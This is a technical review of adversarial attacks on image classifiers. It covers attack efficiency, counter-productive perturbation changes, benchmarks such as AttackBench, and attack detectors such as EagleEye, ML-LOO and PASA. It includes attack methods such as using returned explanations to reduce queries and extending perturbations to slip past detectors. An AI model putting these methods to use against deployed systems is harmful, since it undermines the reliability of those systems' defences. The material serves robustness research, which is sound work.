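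The resets depend on the size of a change, not its effect, so a large counter-productive change could survive, though the results suggest that few do. The table shows the median number of values changed and the seconds per image for σ-zero and two earlier attacks, FMN and Brendel-Bethge, each with 1,000 steps. FMN quickly finds small perturbations, while Brendel-Bethge starts from an image that is already misclassified and moves toward the original.

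| Network | FMN | Brendel-Bethge | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 24 values, 0.22 s | 89 values, 0.71 s | 9 values, 0.31 s |
| CIFAR-10, trained to resist sparse attacks | 52 values, 0.24 s | 34 values, 5.28 s | 32 values, 0.43 s |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 12 values, 0.73 s | 7 values, 232 s | 5 values, 1.18 s |
| ImageNet, robust | 58 values, 4.28 s | 31 values, 178 s | 23 values, 5.72 s |

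σ-zero succeeded on every image for all four networks. The earlier attacks did too, except that FMN reached 99.4% on MNIST. The gain is therefore almost entirely in the number of values changed. FMN's median of 12 on the ordinary ImageNet network was more than twice σ-zero's, so at least half of the images needed far fewer changes than FMN typically made. These extra changes were avoidable, but that does not make them counter-productive.

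A sparser attack can also succeed more often when the number of changes is capped. When each attack could change at most 100 values per image, σ-zero evaded the robust ImageNet network on 78.8% of images, compared with about 66% for two versions of a sparse PGD attack. However, these attacks limit only the number of changes, so each altered value can go anywhere from the minimum to the maximum.

### Costs in queries and time

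Trimming is cheap if the attacker trusts a ranking and expensive if every removal needs a new test. For an attack with 1,000 changes, the methods need roughly these numbers of queries:

| Method | Queries for 1,000 changes |
|---|---|
| Binary search through a ranked list | about 10 |
| One test of each change | 1,000 |
| Restoring one change at a time and retesting the rest | 1,000 to 500,500 |

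HQA-Attack uses the last method. The lower figure applies if it can always restore the first word it tries, and the higher one if it always has to try all the other words first. This is manageable for a sentence but not for a photograph with hundreds of thousands of changed values.

EG-Booster tests each feature with a negative weight only once, but each test depends on the last, so they have to run one after another. On one Tesla K80 graphics card, EG-Booster took an average of 0.55 seconds per image for the MNIST network, 27 seconds for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 82 seconds for the hardened one. Processing 10,000 images with the ordinary CIFAR-10 network would take about 75 hours for each attack. σ-zero took less than two seconds per image on the CIFAR-10 networks in Cinà and colleagues' main comparison, but they used a much faster card, so the times are not directly comparable.

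Explanations can also save queries if the attacker uses them earlier. Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, studied services that return an explanation with each prediction. To reduce the noise in gradients estimated from random directions, their attack mixes the explanation into each direction:

direction = √λ × random direction + √(1 − λ) × explanation

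With λ = 1 the attacker ignores the explanation, and with λ = 0 the attacker relies on it completely. If g is the true gradient, e the explanation scaled to length one, n the number of features, B the number of directions and θ the angle between g and e, the error has two parts:

variance = (1/B) × [λ² × (n + 1) × |g|² + 4λ(1 − λ) × (g·e)²]

squared bias = (1 − λ)² × |g|² × (1 − cos² θ)

For an image with 3,072 features and 100 random directions, using an explanation with λ = 0.5 reduces the variance of the gradient estimate from about 31|g|² to about 7.7|g|². If the cosine between the explanation and the gradient is 0.5, the squared bias adds only 0.19|g|². Quan and colleagues report that their attacks needed only a tenth of the queries to reach the same success rate when they used gradient-based explanations.

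Trying more directions reduces the estimate's variance but not its bias. If an explanation gives a feature the wrong sign, it pushes the estimate for that feature the wrong way every time. Quan and colleagues therefore recommend this attack only when the explanation resembles the gradient. If it does not, the attacker can train a substitute model to match both the predictions and the explanations, and use that model's gradients. Some services return only the absolute value of each weight, which shows how important a feature is but not which way to move it. For these, the attacker makes larger random moves on the important features and infers the direction from the model's scores.

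## What do counter-productive changes mean for robustness tests?

Counter-productive changes can make a classifier look more robust than it is. They can cause an attack to fail when it should have succeeded, or make a successful attack change the input more than it needed to. How much this matters depends on the attack's goal. Benchmarks of whole attacks and research on detecting attacked inputs show that inefficient attacks often mislead testers, but they don't show how much of the inefficiency comes from counter-productive changes.

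### The attack's goal

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks into two families. Fixed-budget attacks search for the largest error they can cause within a given perturbation size, while minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest perturbation that causes a wrong label.

Suppose the margin is linear, starts at −1 and depends on 100 features, each with a weight of +0.2 or −0.2. An attack moves 80 features by the same amount, each in the direction that helps evasion. The table compares three ways of treating the other 20.

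| The other 20 features | Margin at a limit of 0.1 | Margin at a limit of 0.07 | Smallest change per feature that works | L2 size at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the wrong way | +0.2 | −0.16 | 0.083 | 0.83 |
| Left alone | +0.6 | +0.12 | 0.063 | 0.56 |
| Moved the right way | +1.0 | +0.4 | 0.050 | 0.50 |

At a limit of 0.1, the attack succeeds in all three cases, so the counter-productive changes don't affect the evasion rate. At 0.07, they make the attack fail, so a tester would wrongly conclude that the model can withstand changes of that size. A tester who reports the smallest successful change would give 0.083 instead of 0.05, overstating the model's robustness by two thirds.

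Neutral changes do less damage than counter-productive ones. If the 20 features had weights of zero, changing them would not weaken an L-infinity attack. It would still increase the L0 and L2 size of the perturbation, as any unneeded change does. So if a minimum-norm attack under L0 or L2 keeps a change it could have undone while still evading the classifier, it makes the model look more robust than it is, even if that change helped the attack.

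The smallest possible perturbation contains no changes with a negative leave-one-out effect, whichever of the three measures the tester uses. For L-infinity size, this is because undoing such a change would raise the margin, so the attacker could shrink all the remaining changes slightly.

### Does the evasion rate give a false sense of success?

Amich and Eshete argue that counter-productive changes matter for robustness tests, because the tests count an attack as a success even when many of its changes work against it. On average across their eight classifiers, 45% of the altered inputs did not meet their standard for a strong link between the changes and the wrong label. They expect that such attacks might do badly on other kinds of data, such as colour pictures or images that are not centred. They also treat a high share of counter-productive changes as a sign that a model is robust at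 the level of single features.

Their criticism is fair if the aim is to judge how well an attack chooses its changes. But the evasion rate measures how often the classifier fails, and a malware file that passes as benign is a failure even if some of the attack's changes were counter-productive. Their expectation about other data is plausible, but they did not test it.

The claim about robustness is the weakest part of the argument. By this measure the random forest was the most robust of the eight models, yet it misclassified every file once the attacker used explanations to choose features. The measure also depends on the attack as much as on the model, since the original attacks chose features without this guidance.

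A high share of counter-productive changes may be a bad sign for the model. If the model gave the wrong label even though most of the changes pushed it toward the right one, a more careful attacker could probably have succeeded with a smaller perturbation. The share would be evidence of robustness only if attackers could not find the effective changes with more effort. That may be true of an attacker limited to very few queries, but it's a much weaker kind of protection.

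### AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues measured how far attacks fall short of the best known result. They ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For fixed-budget attacks, they searched for the smallest perturbation limit at which the attack still worked, so that they could compare these attacks with minimum-norm attacks on the same scale.

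For each image, they took the smallest successful perturbation that any of the attacks had found. They then plotted the share of images still classified correctly against the size of the perturbation, once for each attack and once for these best results. The score they call optimality compares the areas under the curves:

optimality = (a × s − area for the attack) / (a × s − area for the best results)

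Here a is the accuracy before any attack, and s is the perturbation size at which the best results leave no image correctly classified. Suppose two images are classified correctly at first, and the smallest perturbations known to change that are 0.2 and 0.4. An attack that needs 0.3 and 0.4 has an area of 0.35, compared with 0.30 for the best results. Its optimality is (0.4 − 0.35) / (0.4 − 0.30), or 50%. An attack that matched the best result on every image would score 100%.

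On CIFAR-10, σ-zero scored 98.4% for L0 size. For L-infinity size, a version of Auto-PGD that tries several target classes scored 97.6%, while the single sign step scored about 63%. No attack reached 100%, so a tester gets a stricter result by running several attacks and keeping the strongest attack for each image.

Different implementations of the same attack sometimes scored very differently. When size was measured as the sum of the changes, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, but the version in one popular library scored about 26%. The library's version made five random starts by default, which used up its passes before it could try smaller perturbations. On ImageNet, with size measured by the L-infinity norm, two versions of Auto-PGD scored 97% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the better one used a rescaled margin as its loss, while the other used cross-entropy.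 This fits the earlier point that cross-entropy can reward changes that lower the margin, but the two versions did about equally well on CIFAR-10, so the loss does not always matter much.

In AttackBench, none of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, and nearly all of the high-ranked ones rescaled the gradient so that its length did not determine the length of the step. We would expect this if overshooting causes many counter-productive changes. However, AttackBench records only the perturbation size and number of passes for each image, not the effect of changing each feature, so a low score can come from counter-productive changes, neutral changes or too few passes.

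### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for signs that an attack went wrong while it was running. They propose six:

| Indicator | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or the program cannot compute it |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by an average of at least 10% at random points very close to the image |
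| Silent success | The attack ends with the correct label but had found a wrong one earlier |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps |
| Transfer failure | The input fools a substitute model but not the target |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation |

Silent success comes closest to detecting counter-productive changes. If the margin was above zero at one step and below zero at the end, the steps in between were counter-productive as a group. This happened on 23% of images in the original test of one defence and 33% in that of another. The second defence transformed each image at random, so some of its labels may have changed back by chance. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in four popular libraries returned the last point of the attack even when an earlier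 one had succeeded. Returning the best point instead avoids this problem without knowing which features caused it.

They used the indicators to repair the tests of seven defences, with 100 images per test. The defences kept between 32% and 95% accuracy in the original tests, but at most 9% in the repaired ones. In one case, the original attack had taken only ten steps, and in another the gradients were numerically unusable. These large falls therefore show how badly a weak attack can mislead a tester, but they provide little evidence about counter-productive changes in particular.

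The indicator also raised a warning for six other defences, tested with two versions of Auto-PGD. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker could turn any image into one from another class, so a wrong label is always possible. Yet the unlimited attack failed on two to ten of the ten images tested for each model. The attack must have got stuck, although the indicator does not identify which changes were responsible.

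Pintor and colleagues warn that a test can still overestimate robustness when none of the indicators applies. All six use gradients, losses or labels for the whole input, so an attack could pass every check and still make many counter-productive changes.

### Detectors that rely on small perturbations

Some defences try to detect attacked inputs instead of classifying them correctly. *EagleEye* (Ji, Zhang and Wang, 2018) starts from the idea that attackers make the smallest perturbation that works, which leaves the input just past the boundary between two classes.

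EagleEye measures the distance to the boundary indirectly. It selects eight small regions of the image that strongly affect the output and randomly sets pixels in them to their minimum or maximum value. It raises the share of altered pixels until the label changes. Then it makes at least four altered copies of the image at that share and repeats the measurement on each copy. The copies should lie close to a boundary, so an image that is about as easy to flip as its copies is suspicious. Each copy contributes a score of

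1 / (1 + exp(1 − r))

where r is the share needed to flip the image divided by the share needed to flip the copy. EagleEye flags the image if the average score is below 0.625. If r is the same for every copy, this means flagging the image when r is below about 1.5.

Against four attacks on three datasets, EagleEye caught at least 94% of the attacked images, and at least 87% of the images it flagged had been attacked. It detects a small surplus margin and does not check whether every change was needed. An attack with many counter-productive changes can also stop just past the boundary, and would then look much like an efficient attack.

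An attacker can try to avoid detection by continuing the attack after the label has changed. Ji and colleagues tested this by allowing four times the usual perturbation and requiring the attacked image to end up about as far from a boundary as the original was. On average, this worked on 29% to 40% of images, depending on the dataset, but the saliency-map attack succeeded on 73% of photographs of house numbers. Most of the successful attacks needed more than 2.5 times the original perturbation.

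Ji and colleagues conclude that attackers face a dilemma, because larger perturbations are easier to notice in other ways. Their test probably overstates the difficulty. An attacker only has to pass EagleEye's threshold, not match the original image's distance from the boundary. The attacks in the test also continued with their usual methods or added random changes, instead of optimising directly against the detector.

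### Detectors that rely on attributions

*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) detects attacks from leave-one-out scores. It sets each pixel to zero in turn and records how much the probability of the predicted class falls. These scores vary more between pixels in attacked images than in natural ones. The full method also measures this variation for units inside the network, and trains a simple classifier to separate attacked from natural images.

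Because the method blanks pixels instead of undoing the attacker's changes, a wide spread does not show that an attack contains counter-productive changes.

Detectors are usually measured by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random natural one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.995 on ordinary Carlini-Wagner attacks against a CIFAR-10 network. When Yang and colleagues trained it on attacks with a range of surplus margins, its AUC was 0.988 on attacks with a large surplus but only 0.711 on those with almost none. When set to wrongly flag 1% of natural images, it caught 12% of the attacks with almost no surplus. Yang and colleagues did not test an attack designed to keep the spread of the scores small.

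The related approach in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) masks a few features with high attributions, which tends to change the label of an attacked image but not of a natural one. A small surplus margin could explain this, since losing a little support for the wrong class would then change the label.

Newer work casts doubt on the assumption that attacked images lie close to a decision boundary. In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) add random noise to an image and measure how much the logits and attributions change. On MNIST, these generally changed more for attacked images than for natural ones, but on CIFAR-10 they changed less, especially when the adversarial perturbation was large. They attribute the smaller changes to these images lying far from the decision boundary. This makes sense for fixed-budget attacks, which often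 continue well after the label has changed.

They also compared several detectors that need no attacked images for training:

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10, VGG network | CIFAR-10, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified ML-LOO | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Noise test from an earlier detector, TWS | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| PASA | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The figures are average AUC scores. The simplified ML-LOO used integrated gradients instead of leave-one-out scores and omitted the units inside the network, so its poor results on CIFAR-10 do not refute the original method. They do suggest that a wide spread of attributions alone is not a reliable sign of an attack. The noise test's score of 0.37 means it usually rated the natural images as more suspicious than the adversarial ones.

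Stronger attacks have defeated other detectors almost completely. Pintor and colleagues re-tested one component of TWS, which also counts the steps needed to cross a decision boundary. Accuracy under attack fell from 77% to 1% after they doubled the number of steps and rescaled the gradients. For another detector, which assigns suspicious inputs to an extra class, accuracy fell from 75% to 3% when the attack also avoided that class. Bhusal and colleagues report that PASA remained competitive with other detectors against an attacker who knew about it, but this does not mean it caught most of the attacks.

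Whether a change is counter-productive also depends on whether the system includes a detector. Suppose a change lowers the attack margin from 0.5 to 0.3 but makes the detector classify the image as normal. The change weakens the attack on the classifier but helps the attack on the whole system, so a tester who removed it for lowering the margin would make the overall attack worse.

### What could a tester report besides the evasion rate?

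| Measure | What it can reveal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at several perturbation sizes, using the best of several attacks | Whether one inefficient attack made the model look robust | Strong for image classifiers, from AttackBench |
| The best point each attack reached, and the six failure indicators | Whether an attack stopped too early, got stuck or moved past a success | Good, but mainly from defences whose original tests were already known to be flawed |
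| Leave-one-out effects, including their signs | How many changes in the finished attack were counter-productive | Follows from the definition, but no published counts for strong attacks |
| The share of failed attacks that succeed once the tester undoes counter-productive changes | How often such changes altered the result of the test | Not yet tried separately from other improvements |
| The share of changed features that LIME or SHAP assigns to the true class | Which features might be worth checking | Weak as a measure of either efficiency or robustness |

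Testers should start with the first two measures, because these have already exposed large errors in robustness tests. Leave-one-out effects would be most useful for failed attacks, where undoing a change could alter the result. But measuring all of them for a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,073 forward passes, more than AttackBench allows for an entire attack. A tester could save passes by using gradients to choose which changes to undo, then checking the margin after undoing each one.

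Because undoing changes takes extra passes, the tester should also continue a second copy of the failed attack in the usual way for the same number of passes. If undoing changes produces more successes than continuing the attack, counter-productive changes were probably a real weakness of the original test.
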